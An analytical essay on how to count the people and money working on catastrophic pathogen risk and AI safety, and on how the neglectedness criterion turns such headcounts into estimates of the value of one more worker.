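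Screening orders for synthetic DNA reduces the risk before any release. Some companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and what they want, but others don't. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* (2026), Snyder-Beattie prioritises screening because he thinks most of the risk, leaving aside AI systems acting on their own, comes from individuals and groups outside governments. Many such people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and screening keeps the technology from them. He also expects screening to be easier to achieve than verifying the weapons treaty, which targets states. He says these judgements rely on "vibes and heuristics" and are much less certain than his argument about the body.

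The fellowship's organisers have less faith in screening and in safeguards on AI models. They want both improved, but point out that prevention has to work every time because a single successful attack may be enough. Bakerlee also expects most preventive measures to fall short more often than stockpiles, though he thinks successful ones would be among the best things anyone could do. I would still count spending on screening in full, because it targets the right risk even if it fails more often, and how much it achieves is a question of tractability.

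### Spending that mostly does not

Work on antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, is the example with the clearest argument. Gregory Lewis, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic that a biological event probably has to kill about 10% of humanity before it begins to threaten civilisation. An attempt to model the worst case for resistance gave 100 million deaths over 35 years, which he considered too pessimistic. His simplest argument is that humanity spent most of its history without antibiotics, so losing them would return us to conditions we have already survived.

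Lewis cites a paper by Saskia Popescu that calls antimicrobial resistance an existential threat, partly because many people who die in flu outbreaks die of bacterial infections that follow the flu, and resistance would make such an outbreak much worse. But this argument concerns the severity of pandemics in general and gives no particular reason to expect more than 10% of humanity to die. This count therefore excludes spending on resistance, although that spending can save a great many lives.

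Snyder-Beattie gives low weight to measures against laboratory accidents. He assigns only about 5% of the risk to accidents by well-intentioned scientists, mostly as an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, because he doubts that anyone would unintentionally make a weapon capable of ending civilisation. Mirror bacteria are the one exception he knows of. He is more worried about accidents in state weapons programmes, which account for over 80% of the risk he assigns to those programmes, but rules for civilian laboratories would do little about them.

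Bakerlee also gives little weight to protecting crops. He assigns less than 5% of the risk to attacks on agriculture, because crop diseases tend to spread slowly, farmers grow many different crops, and people could make some food from natural gas in an emergency. He does want larger food stockpiles, but his reason is that mirror bacteria could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. A programme that controls one wheat disease would do very little to prepare for that.

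The largest disagreement is over vaccines and drugs, which greatly affect any estimate because governments spend so much on them. Snyder-Beattie calls listing possible pathogens and developing treatments for each a "fundamentally doomed approach", since an attacker can switch to one that isn't on the list. He adds that even broad-spectrum drugs, which work against many related pathogens, might be too narrow or too weak.

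80,000 Hours is more positive about broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs, because they make an attack harder and give anyone who knows the world has good defences less reason to attempt one. This deterrent effect seems plausible for a government with something to lose, but weaker for a group that wants to cause as much death as possible and is willing to look for a gap in those defences.

Snyder-Beattie also thinks society would eventually need vaccines to return to normal, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. He ranks vaccines below respirators because a stockpile has to exist before the emergency, and scientists can only design the right vaccine once they know the pathogen. So it makes sense to count factories and methods that could produce a new vaccine quickly, and to give little weight to one more vaccine for a known disease.

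Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, interviewed policymakers and biosecurity experts in 2023 and similarly concluded that existing resources as a whole generally don't prioritize catastrophic scenarios. It was trying to persuade donors to fill the gap, but 80,000 Hours agrees that little of the money targets the worst pandemics, even though it thinks many ordinary preparations help against them.

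### A low and a high estimate

Lewis estimated the useful part of this spending by adjusting the total, billions of dollars a year, for quality. He arrived at about $1 billion, most of it from work that helped with the worst risks but wasn't explicitly about them. He called the adjustment a guess, and it is now several years old.

| What counts | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs aimed at existential risk from pathogens (Bakerlee) | About 160 people | Part-time and indirect work adds nothing |
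| Biosecurity grants from one large funder (Coefficient Giving) | Over $150 million so far in 2026 | Other funders of targeted work add little |
| All relevant spending, adjusted for quality (Lewis) | About $1 billion a year | His guess at the adjustment is right and still applies |
| All spending that lowers the chance of a worst-case pandemic (80,000 Hours) | Probably under $10 billion a year | Every such dollar counts in full, however little it helps |

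The best low estimate is Bakerlee's 160 people. This is the right figure for someone who believes that the main danger is a pathogen like mirror bacteria and that ordinary preparations would do almost nothing against it. It is also roughly right for someone considering a job that exists only because of the extreme risk, such as drafting restrictions on mirror bacteria, since few public health officials would otherwise do that work.

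Lewis's $1 billion makes a better high estimate than 80,000 Hours' ceiling of $10 billion, because Lewis gives less weight to spending that helps less. If one full-time worker costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $1 billion would pay for about 5,000 people, roughly 30 times the low estimate. Much of the money buys drugs and equipment, so this isn't a count of actual specialists. The high estimate suits someone who expects an engineered pandemic to resemble a much worse COVID-19 and therefore gives a lot of credit to respirators, ventilation and fast vaccine production.

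Both estimates are accurate for what they count. But on the simplest model of diminishing returns, an extra person looks about 30 times as valuable with the low estimate of 160 as with the high one. Using the low estimate in that calculation gives all the other work a weight of zero, and anyone who uses it should be willing to defend that assumption.

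## How a small field is turned into a high marginal value

Estimating how much good one more person would do from the number already working on a problem requires a formula and an assumption about returns. The formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, which is usually that each doubling of effort achieves the same amount. A decent argument supports this assumption, but it concerns all the work done on a problem before time runs out, and people often apply it to the number of workers this year.

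### Three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the ITN criteria as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When you multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value.

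Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, that 100 people work on it, and that a 1% increase in staff would solve another 0.1% of it. One new person is a 1% increase, so that person solves 0.1% of the problem and saves 1,000 lives. If 1,000 people worked on it instead, and a 1% increase still solved 0.1%, one new person would be a 0.1% increase and would save 100 lives.

The formula alone gives no reason to expect more from a small field, because tractability could be lower there by exactly as much as neglectedness is higher. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the multiplication is correct however progress depends on effort. A 2022 post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives an example in which the two differences cancel out: clearing a huge pile of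 trash from a backyard. If each worker clears 0.1% of the pile, doubling a crew of 10 clears another 1%, and doubling a crew of 100 clears another 10%. The job is ten times more neglected with the small crew but also ten times less tractable, so a new worker achieves the same in either crew.

A small headcount means a high marginal value only if tractability stays roughly constant as the field grows. If it does, each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Returns are then logarithmic, so marginal value is proportional to 1 divided by the resources already in the field.

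Founders Pledge instead defines tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness becomes one of several things that determine tractability, along with the strength of the opposition, the political and economic incentives, and how much coordination a solution needs. Its researchers rank problems by dividing each one's importance by the resources it receives, then judge whether the other influences on tractability differ enough to overturn the ranking. For example, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewable energy as a response to climate change, but it is arguably also less popular, regardless of how much effort goes into it.

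This version gives a rough ranking but no number. It still relies on the assumption about returns, because dividing importance by resources makes sense only if each person can achieve less on a problem that has more resources. It also requires people to judge how tractable a problem would be if it were as crowded as another, which is hard to imagine for a field as small as work on mirror bacteria.

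Critics of the 80,000 Hours version question the need for the headcount, since anyone who can fill in all three ratios already knows the marginal value. The best reply is that most people find it easier to guess what doubling the number of AI safety researchers would do than what another $1,000 would do. But the answer is still a guess, and a carefully researched headcount beside it can make the result look better founded than it is. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on these back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs), calls this "conclusion-laundering" because it makes the author's opinions look like an independent estimate.

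### Why returns might be logarithmic

The derivation comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Global Priorities Project in 2014. The paper covers problems that only have to be solved once and don't closely resemble any others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, an old puzzle about prime numbers. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the resources either of these would take, whereas anyone can make a fair estimate of the cost of giving every child a laptop.

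He made one large simplification, which is that each problem has a threshold. Effort below the threshold achieves nothing, and reaching it solves the problem completely. Suppose that the threshold lies somewhere between *a* and *b* person-years, and that we are so ignorant that every order of magnitude in between seems equally likely. The threshold is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the world puts in *R* person-years altogether, the chance of success is the fraction of the range that *R* has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

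chance of success = ln(*R*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the chance that one more person-year makes the difference:

marginal chance of success = 1 / (*R* × ln(*b*/*a*))

Multiplying by the good a solution would do gives the marginal value. Since *a* and *b* don't change as people work, the marginal value is proportional to 1/*R*.

For example, if *a* = 100 and *b* = 1,000,000 person-years, the range covers four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5.

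| Total effort (person-years) | Chance of success | Chance that one more person-year makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 92,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 1 in 921,000 |

This derivation assumes a single, all-or-nothing project. Returns diminish because going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years is as likely to cross the threshold as going from 100,000 to 200,000, but the second step takes a hundred times as much work. The usual reason to expect diminishing returns, that people take the best projects first, doesn't apply when there is only one project.

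By the same reasoning, people can easily overestimate the value of extra work on problems that they expect the world to narrowly fail to solve. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 10,000 person-years and the world is on course to supply 9,000. With the range in the table, another 1,000 person-years raise the chance of success by only 1.1 percentage points, whereas someone who treats the guess as certain will think they guarantee success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems: you probably won't make the difference, but a small chance of doing so can still justify the effort.

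Greater uncertainty about the threshold lowers marginal value further. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 10 to 10,000,000 person-years, the range is 50% wider on a logarithmic scale, so one more person-year is worth a third less.

The table gives the chances as estimated before any work begins. If 10,000 person-years of work have not produced a solution, and people could recognise one, the threshold must be above 10,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore excludes the part of the range already covered. This raises the chance that the next person-year produces a solution from 1 in 92,000 to 1 in 46,000. After 100,000 person-years without a solution, the chance is about 1 in 230,000. A tenfold increase in past work therefore reduces marginal value fivefold, a slower decline than 1/*R*. It is unclear whether this correction applies to existential risks, because the absence of a catastrophe so far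 doesn't show whether enough work has been done.

This reasoning is for someone who knows very little about a problem, and anyone who knows more should use that knowledge. For instance, if a problem has a large minimum cost, the first few doublings of spending give no return. Real beliefs also tend to be strongest somewhere in the middle of the range and weaker towards the ends. In Cotton-Barratt's example, treating them as flat gave an error of not much more than a factor of two over the central part of the range. That is accurate enough for comparing fields that differ a hundredfold in size, but not for fields that differ by a factor of two or three.

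### Fields with many problems

AI safety and biosecurity each consist of many problems, and solving some of them helps even if others remain unsolved. A stockpile of respirators, for example, does some good even if nobody screens orders for synthetic DNA. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4* of the same series, argued that a field made up of many different problems should also have roughly logarithmic returns, and that these returns should be observable.

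The theory behind this assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not worth more on average. If people solve the easiest problems first, they might solve ten that take about one person-year each, then ten that take about ten person-years each, then ten that take about a hundred. Solving each group does about as much good as solving the one before, but takes ten times as much work. Choosing problems by the ratio of benefit to work required gives a similar pattern.

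The result is weaker if people can't tell which problems are easy and so work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, a field had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, marginal value fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems over a wider range of difficulty, marginal value fell by a factor of 1.9.

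Evidence for logarithmic returns comes mainly from fields where resources grew exponentially while results grew linearly. Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978. The number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has also failed to keep up with research spending, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy drugs may not be the whole explanation. These cases make logarithmic returns a reasonable default for research, but none of them involves preventing a catastrophe, where there is no steady supply of discoveries or approvals to count.

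Some evidence suggests that the value of an additional person declines more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors. The number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress works the same way, quadrupling the size of a new field halves the value of one more person instead of quartering it. Work on existential risk from AI and pathogens is young by the standards of science, so the square-root model may fit it better. But this evidence comes from a single study, and the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

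### 160 people and 1,100 people

Comparing the two fields shows how much depends on the assumption. Bakerlee counted about 160 people working full-time on existential risk from pathogens, and McAleese counted about 1,100 in AI safety. Suppose for now that the problems are equally important and equally tractable, so that at the same headcount, the same percentage increase in effort would solve the same share of each.

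| Total progress grows with | Marginal value | One more person on pathogens, compared with one more on AI |
|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of effort | falls in proportion to effort | 6.9 times as valuable |
| the square root of effort | falls in proportion to the square root of effort | 2.6 times as valuable |
| effort itself (constant returns) | does not fall | equally valuable |

The figure of 6.9 is 1,100 divided by 160, and 2.6 is the square root of 6.9. So the same two headcounts can support a strong preference for pathogens, a mild one or none.

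Even a factor of 6.9 is small by the standards of 80,000 Hours, which devised the formula. It scores each criterion on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so a field with 100 full-time staff gets eight points for neglectedness and one with 1,000 gets six. On that scale, pathogens score about 7.6 and AI about 5.9, a gap of 1.7. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when the total scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100, and regards a difference of three or less as more of a close call.

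The scale also has a column for money, and 80,000 Hours advises using whichever column shows the field to be more crowded. Coefficient Giving has made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far in 2026, which would lower the score for pathogens from 7.6 to about 5.6. By this method, the headcount of 160 understates how crowded work on pathogens is. Spending on AI safety could lower that field's score too, so the comparison might still favour pathogens.

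Differences in tractability could easily reverse the result, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Humanity could probably do better than that even on a very hard problem, such as starting a Mars colony. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would almost certainly solve it. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall within this 100-fold range.

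This helps when comparing AI safety with a field thousands of times its size, but not much when one field is seven times larger than the other, because a factor of seven is well within that range. The reasoning also assumes logarithmic returns and a problem that people know how to start on and can solve in principle, unlike building a perpetual motion machine.

Importance matters as much as neglectedness. Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the two risks make AI about 7 to 30 times more important than pathogens. By headcount, biosecurity is 6.9 times more neglected. If the two fields are equally tractable, that roughly offsets the lower estimate but falls well short of the higher one. So her view that some people should move from AI to biosecurity requires either a larger difference in neglectedness than these counts show or another reason, such as better opportunities in biosecurity.

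The two counts also follow different rules, and both leave people out. A total of 2,000 to 3,000 for AI would raise the ratio from 6.9 to between 12.5 and 19. Lewis's estimate of useful spending on pathogens would pay for the equivalent of roughly 5,000 workers. If that figure instead replaced the pathogen count of 160, the comparison would reverse, and one more person would be 4.5 times as valuable in AI.

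### Total effort, not this year's headcount

In the derivation, *R* is the total effort that goes into a problem, including work that nobody has done yet. A headcount gives only the effort per year. If 1,100 people work on AI safety now and their number grows by 21% a year, they will supply about 30,000 person-years over the next ten years:

1,100 × (1.21^10 − 1) / 0.21 ≈ 30,000

If the field grew by 35% a year, which is closer to its actual growth since 2015, the total would be about 60,000 person-years. Past work adds little, since even if the field had always grown by 21% a year, it would have done only between 5,000 and 6,500 person-years of work so far.

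Putting 1,100 into the formula instead of 30,000 makes a person-year look 27 times as valuable as it is. With the illustrative range of 100 to 1,000,000 person-years, one more person-year has about a 1 in 276,000 chance of making the difference, not the 1 in 10,000 that the mistake gives. A person who joined now and stayed for the whole ten years would have about a 1 in 28,000 chance. If leaving the problem unsolved meant a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, that person's work would save over 14,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. Because the range is invented, this shows only that correcting the mistake doesn't make the value trivial.

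The correction leaves the ratio between two fields unchanged only if they grow at the same rate. If the number of people working on pathogens also grows by 21% a year, they will supply about 4,400 person-years in ten years, and the ratio stays at 6.9. If the number stays at 160, the total is 1,600 and the ratio is 19. If it grows by 50% a year, the total is about 18,000 and the ratio is 1.7. That rate may be plausible, since Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have recently grown even faster. So a forecast of how many people will join over the next decade can matter more than an accurate count of how many work in the field now.

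An earlier deadline also makes each unit of work more valuable, because less work will go into the problem in total (Future of Humanity Institute technical report, 2015). At 21% growth, the AI safety field will supply about 4,000 person-years in the next three years. With a three-year deadline, one more person-year is over seven times as valuable as it would be with a ten-year deadline. But a new recruit has only three years to contribute instead of ten, so their total work is about 2.2 times as valuable. This favours people who can be useful soon over people who need years of training.

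For some research the annual figure is the right one. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, considered inventions that bring a benefit every year once they exist. Extra work then mainly brings the invention forward, and the amount of time it saves depends on how much others are spending per year. He took fusion as an example. If the world spends $5 billion a year on it, if fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and if there is a 50% chance of success by the time total effort has grown a hundredfold, then each extra dollar brings about $22 in benefits:

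0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ 22

Cotton-Barratt noticed that the terms of this model match importance, tractability and neglectedness, although he hadn't set out to reproduce them. But the main value of protection against an existential catastrophe, unlike that of fusion, comes from having it ready in time. Finishing a year early adds little if the danger is still ten years away. So for existential risks, the total effort before the deadline is the better measure.

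In AI safety, that total is even harder to forecast because AI systems might take over much of the research. If they do, the effective effort could be far more than 30,000 person-years, and human headcounts would no longer measure it.

### Narrow and broad problems

The headcount also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Bakerlee estimates that about 10 people work full-time on mirror bacteria, compared with 160 on existential risk from pathogens in general. With logarithmic returns, the smaller headcount alone would make a new person 16 times as valuable on mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria are only part of the risk from pathogens, so the narrower problem is also less important.

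If mirror bacteria make up one sixteenth of the risk, or about 6%, the narrow problem has about 6% of the field's people and 6% of its importance. A new person then does as much good there as in the field as a whole, assuming the two are equally tractable. If mirror bacteria make up 30% of the risk, a new person does almost five times as much good there, and if they make up 1%, about a sixth as much. The small headcount is therefore useful only with an estimate of mirror bacteria's share of the risk.

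Defining a problem too narrowly gives absurd results. Suppose it costs the same to help any person in extreme poverty, and that helping one particular person who receives no aid counts as a cause. That cause has no resources, so dividing by resources makes it look infinitely valuable, although by assumption helping this person is no better than helping anyone else. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, and it tells users to judge importance and neglectedness for the same problem. It doesn't object to narrow problems as such. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it really is an unusually promising part of global health.

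A subtler error is to estimate the importance of a broad problem but count only the people working on a narrow one. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* gives the example of improving how institutions make decisions. Better decisions by governments and companies would bring enormous benefits, and few people describe their job as improving institutional decision-making. But many others make institutions work better without calling it that, so the area is much less neglected than it looks. Someone would make the same error by multiplying the whole existential risk from pathogens by the neglectedness of a field of 160 people.

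80,000 Hours can use the low count without this error because it usually counts only people who work on the problem deliberately and then lowers tractability to allow for everyone else. Suppose the useful work on pathogens is equivalent to that of 5,000 people, including the 160 specialists. Doubling the specialists increases the total by 3%. If doubling all the work would solve 7.5% of the problem, doubling the specialists alone would solve about 0.3%. With this adjustment, the marginal value is nearly the same as when starting from 5,000. Using 160 and keeping tractability at 7.5% makes a new person look more than 20 times as valuable. The comparison between 160 and 1,100 people has this weakness because it held tractability equal, although outsiders probably do a larger share of the work on pathogens than on AI.

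Broad definitions can also mislead. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes a trick it calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Someone starts with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then widens the problem to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because almost nobody is trying to reach the added group. If you assume that tractability fell by at most a factor of 100, the problem looks at least ten times more pressing, although the next dollar would still go to vaccinating the same 100 people.

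People can overstate the marginal value of work on existential risk without meaning to. "Making advanced AI go well" includes far more than any current researcher knows how to influence, so the problem is hugely important, but the next person who joins may be unable to affect most of what makes it important. The post's remedy is to define the problem by the work being counted. For the 160 people in biosecurity, that means asking how much of the risk their kind of work could remove, and using only that part as the importance of the problem.

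## When an extra person adds little, or does harm

Even a careful definition of neglectedness and an accurate count of the people working on a problem don't show that one more person would achieve much. The first few people to work on some problems achieve almost nothing, and sometimes a newcomer can make a problem worse.

### *Against neglectedness*

*Against neglectedness*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum no later than June 2018, criticizes the weight that 80,000 Hours gives to headcounts and budgets. Its writer, whom commenters call Sacha, raises three main objections.

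Some problems yield little or no good until the whole solution is in place. Sacha calls these "clustered value problems" and gives the examples of eliminating a disease, developing a vaccine, and building a safe AI, if any flaw in the AI could still lead to disaster. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so the thousandth person matters as much as the first, as long as somebody finishes the job.

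Some biosecurity problems partly fit this description. Instructions for building a home clean room might save few people if the room cuts particles by a factor of 100 and survival requires a factor of 1,000. A ban on mirror bacteria has a gap until every capable country adopts it, though each national ban still reduces the number of laboratories that could make them. In AI, the dispute over who really works on aligning superintelligent systems is partly about whether the problem is clustered. People who think only a complete method will do believe it is, while those who expect partly reliable systems to help align their successors don't.

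Sacha also objects that the heuristic ignores how steeply returns fall. The essay's alternative is to estimate the steepness from a field's history. If total progress grows with *R*^*D*, where *R* is the resources used so far, the next unit adds

(*R* + 1)^*D* − *R*^*D*

The square-root model is the case *D* = 0.5, in which an extra person adds 2.6 times as much to a field of 160 people as to one of 1,100. With *D* = 0.9, the factor is only 1.2. Sacha expects returns to fall more slowly on larger problems, because they contain more tasks at each level of difficulty. Building a robust system of global governance, for instance, involves far more work than eliminating one parasitic disease. But Sacha doesn't estimate *D* for any field and admits that this would be hard.

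A commenter found a smaller fault of the same kind in the 80,000 Hours formula. Suppose each person in a poor village has received $2,000, which has added 9 units of wellbeing out of a possible 15. A total of $3,000 would add 12 units and $4,000 would add 14, so the next $1,000 would add 3. If you estimate tractability from a doubling of the money, which adds 5 units, and credit the next $1,000 with half of that, you get 2.5. The formula spreads the gain evenly over the doubling, so it undervalues the next dollar when returns diminish.

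The third objection is that you can learn more from a brief look at a problem than from the number of people working on it. Sacha's main example is the 80,000 Hours profile of climate change, which listed the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. That figure doesn't show whether good projects remain, and one commenter suggested that there might be room for $10 billion before returns start to diminish. Sacha also thinks that a few unusual people make most of the progress on any problem, so a person's fit for the work can matter more than how crowded the field is.

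Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that its framework does include personal fit, which can change the comparison between two problems by a factor of up to 100. The organisation later accepted that objections like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but denied that they reverse their ranking. It added that its overall judgement already put the two closer together than the formula alone does.

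Other commenters defended the heuristic itself. One argued that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same work. Sacha answered that this depends on the share of useful roles already filled, so a large field that is one third full can offer more than a small one that is half full. Another commenter pointed out that returns diminish even if everyone else chooses projects at random, because they will take some of the best ones by chance. In that case, a less crowded field is better only for a newcomer who can choose better than they do.

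Another suggestion was to measure a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. Quadrupling the funding then doubles what one more person adds to effective resources. But if progress is logarithmic in effective resources, the new money gives no extra reason to join the field, because its effective resources have also doubled and one more person adds only as much progress as before.

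Sacha came to agree that, all else equal, neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field, but still considered it one minor influence among many. The first and third objections weaken the neglectedness argument more than the second does. A slower fall in returns only shrinks a small field's advantage, whereas a clustered problem can reverse it, and a brief look is often the only way to find out whether the problem is clustered.

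### A problem with a threshold

A simple formula shows how the reversal happens. Let *R* be the total effort that goes into a problem before the deadline, in person-years, and let *K* be the effort that would give an even chance of solving it:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*K*/*R*)^3)

If *K* is 10,000, the chance of success is 0.1% with 1,000 person-years, 11% with 5,000 and 89% with 20,000. The table shows how much one more person-year adds to that chance, in millionths. Its last two columns are for people who don't know *K* and think every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely.

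| Total effort (person-years) | *K* is 10,000 | *K* is between 100 and 1,000,000 | *K* is between 10,000 and 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 108 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 59 | 22 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

When *K* is known to be 10,000, one more person-year raises the chance of success by about 0.000003 after 1,000 person-years of work, 0.00006 after 5,000 and 0.000015 after 20,000. Of these three points, the most neglected is where the extra person-year adds the least. The added value peaks at around 7,900 person-years and stays above its level at 1,000 until about 31,000.

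Averaging over an unknown *K* restores the usual argument. In the middle column, another person-year is worth most at the most neglected point, and its value is inversely proportional to total effort, as with logarithmic returns. At 1,000 person-years, nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the problem is fairly easy, with *K* near 1,000.

The last column applies when there is good evidence that *K* is at least 10,000, which rules out the easy cases. In that column, one more person-year is worth over 40 times as much at 20,000 as at 1,000. Such evidence might be the known cost of a factory, or a treaty that takes effect only after dozens of governments ratify it. A feeling that the problem is hard isn't enough, because people easily misjudge difficulty by a factor of ten.

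So the neglectedness argument is more reliable for a whole field than for a single project within it. Nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe, but someone who wants to stockpile respirators for a country's essential workers can get a price. If the price is far more than anyone will pay, a few respirators would still protect the people who wore them, but the fact that no one else is buying them doesn't strengthen the case for buying a few to keep the country running.

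Expected growth matters here too. At McAleese's growth rate, AI safety will supply about 30,000 person-years of work over ten years, which puts it beyond the bottom row of the table. Ten people working on mirror bacteria for ten years would supply only 100. If the mirror bacteria problem has a high threshold and nobody else joins, all ten could be on the flat part of the curve.

### Why returns can rise at first

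The most obvious reason an extra person may add little is that a very neglected cause needs a lot of groundwork first. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, described how he had seen it as an advantage that almost nobody was trying to help animals such as fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. He changed his mind when he noticed that anyone who started would have to build up the knowledge from nothing, found an organisation staffed by beginners, train them without mentors, and win support from people who had never heard of the problem. A well-known cause already has teachers, and organisations that can use a donation at once.

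A field may also need to learn which goals are worth pursuing. In *saulius's Quick takes*, Šimčikas wrote that wild animal welfare seemed too neglected for large immediate results, because nobody had yet found the equivalent of the reforms that campaigners seek for farmed animals. The first people in such a field mostly make the later ones more productive. He doesn't conclude that they should stay away, since what they learn about the cause can be worth more than the effort and money needed to set up the field.

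Because of set-up costs, one person or one dollar may also be the wrong unit for measuring marginal value. A commenter on *A cause can be too neglected* proposed using the amount someone is prepared to invest instead. A small grant might not cover a new organisation's first year, while one five times as large might fund it until it produces something. Donors who spread their money thinly over many neglected problems can therefore fail to get work started on any of them.

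Another commenter thought that AI safety was still on the flat part of the curve in 2020, because nobody was building anything like a dangerous AI yet and research papers only led to more papers. That is much less true now that so many safety researchers study existing models. It could still apply to the dozen or so theorists whose results nobody can yet test on a superintelligent system.

Small efforts to test the safeguards at companies that make synthetic DNA have helped, but a larger effort might help more than in proportion to its size. Bakerlee says that one-off tests of whether a bad actor could get past the safeguards have found worrying holes, and that these findings influenced both the companies and senior policymakers. But he knows of almost nobody doing such tests continuously. A permanent team could build working relationships with companies and police in several countries and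 check whether each hole stayed closed, which someone hired for one audit can't do.

Credibility can work similarly. The 38 scientists' warning about mirror bacteria presumably made it easier for the next person to get a hearing from a ministry. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues more broadly for joining causes that already have momentum, where extra support can speed up large changes under way. In the threshold example, such a cause has moved from 1,000 to 5,000 person-years, and one more supporter counts for 20 times as much as it did before.

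It is unclear how far these cases generalise. Oesterheld argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape, so the amount already invested isn't enough to determine the value of the next dollar. 80,000 Hours doubts that returns rise across whole problem areas, except perhaps at very small scales, and thinks rising returns are more common inside organisations. That doubt seems right for AI safety and biosecurity as a whole, since both now have funders, employers and experienced staff. But a new specialty with three people in it is more like a new organisation, so its returns may still be rising.

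### Why they fall later

Bakerlee's list of ten biosecurity projects is an example of people taking the best projects first. He says the list would be longer if grantees and colleagues weren't already working on several others. A newcomer chooses from the projects that are left, but these still include some Bakerlee considers urgent, so returns may have fallen only a little.

Later recruits will also add less on average, unless growth brings in skills that the founders lacked. Organisations try to hire the strongest candidates first, and the people who care most about a problem tend to arrive before anyone has to recruit them. Bakerlee wants people with commitment and good judgement who can take charge of a project, and he doesn't think his field is usually short of biology training. A larger field may find more of the people he wants by looking in more places.

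Every newcomer also takes up other people's time. Ten people can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, so keeping everyone informed gets harder faster than the field grows. New staff need managers and mentors, who may be scarce and who do less of their own work while training a recruit. If the recruit soon leaves, the field may have lost more work than it gained.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

A person can also do more harm than good. In AI safety, one worry is that research meant to make systems safer, such as training them to follow instructions, also makes them more capable or easier to sell. 80,000 Hours' *Accidental harm* archive includes its review of whether to work at a frontier AI company.

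Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and that the safety field grows by 21% a year from 1,100 people. In the tenth year it would have about 6,100 people, doing nearly 17 person-years of work every day. Someone who worked on safety for the whole decade would add ten person-years, but if they also brought dangerous AI forward by more than about 14 hours, less safety work would be done in total before it arrived.

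Fourteen hours may be close to one AI builder's share of ten years of progress. If the 11,000 employees of the four companies in Glass.ai's count were responsible for all of that progress in equal shares, each would account for about eight hours, or 16 if only half of them build AI. A safety researcher whose results were a tenth as useful for making AI more powerful as an AI builder's would then deprive the field of about one person-year and contribute ten.

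That is reassuring for typical research but not for exceptional ideas. A technique that every company adopted and that saved a week would eliminate almost 120 person-years of safety work, equal to 12 people's work over the decade. Researchers with the best chance of finding something widely useful most need to think about this. But the calculation assumes that all safety work is equally valuable, and a technique that solved a central problem could easily be worth more than the lost week.

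### Publicity and policy

A more direct danger in biosecurity is that a warning can teach people how to do harm. In 80,000 Hours' example, a newcomer learns that a technology could be used as a catastrophic weapon and warns people so that policymakers will respond. The warning may instead give the idea to someone who wants to use it. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

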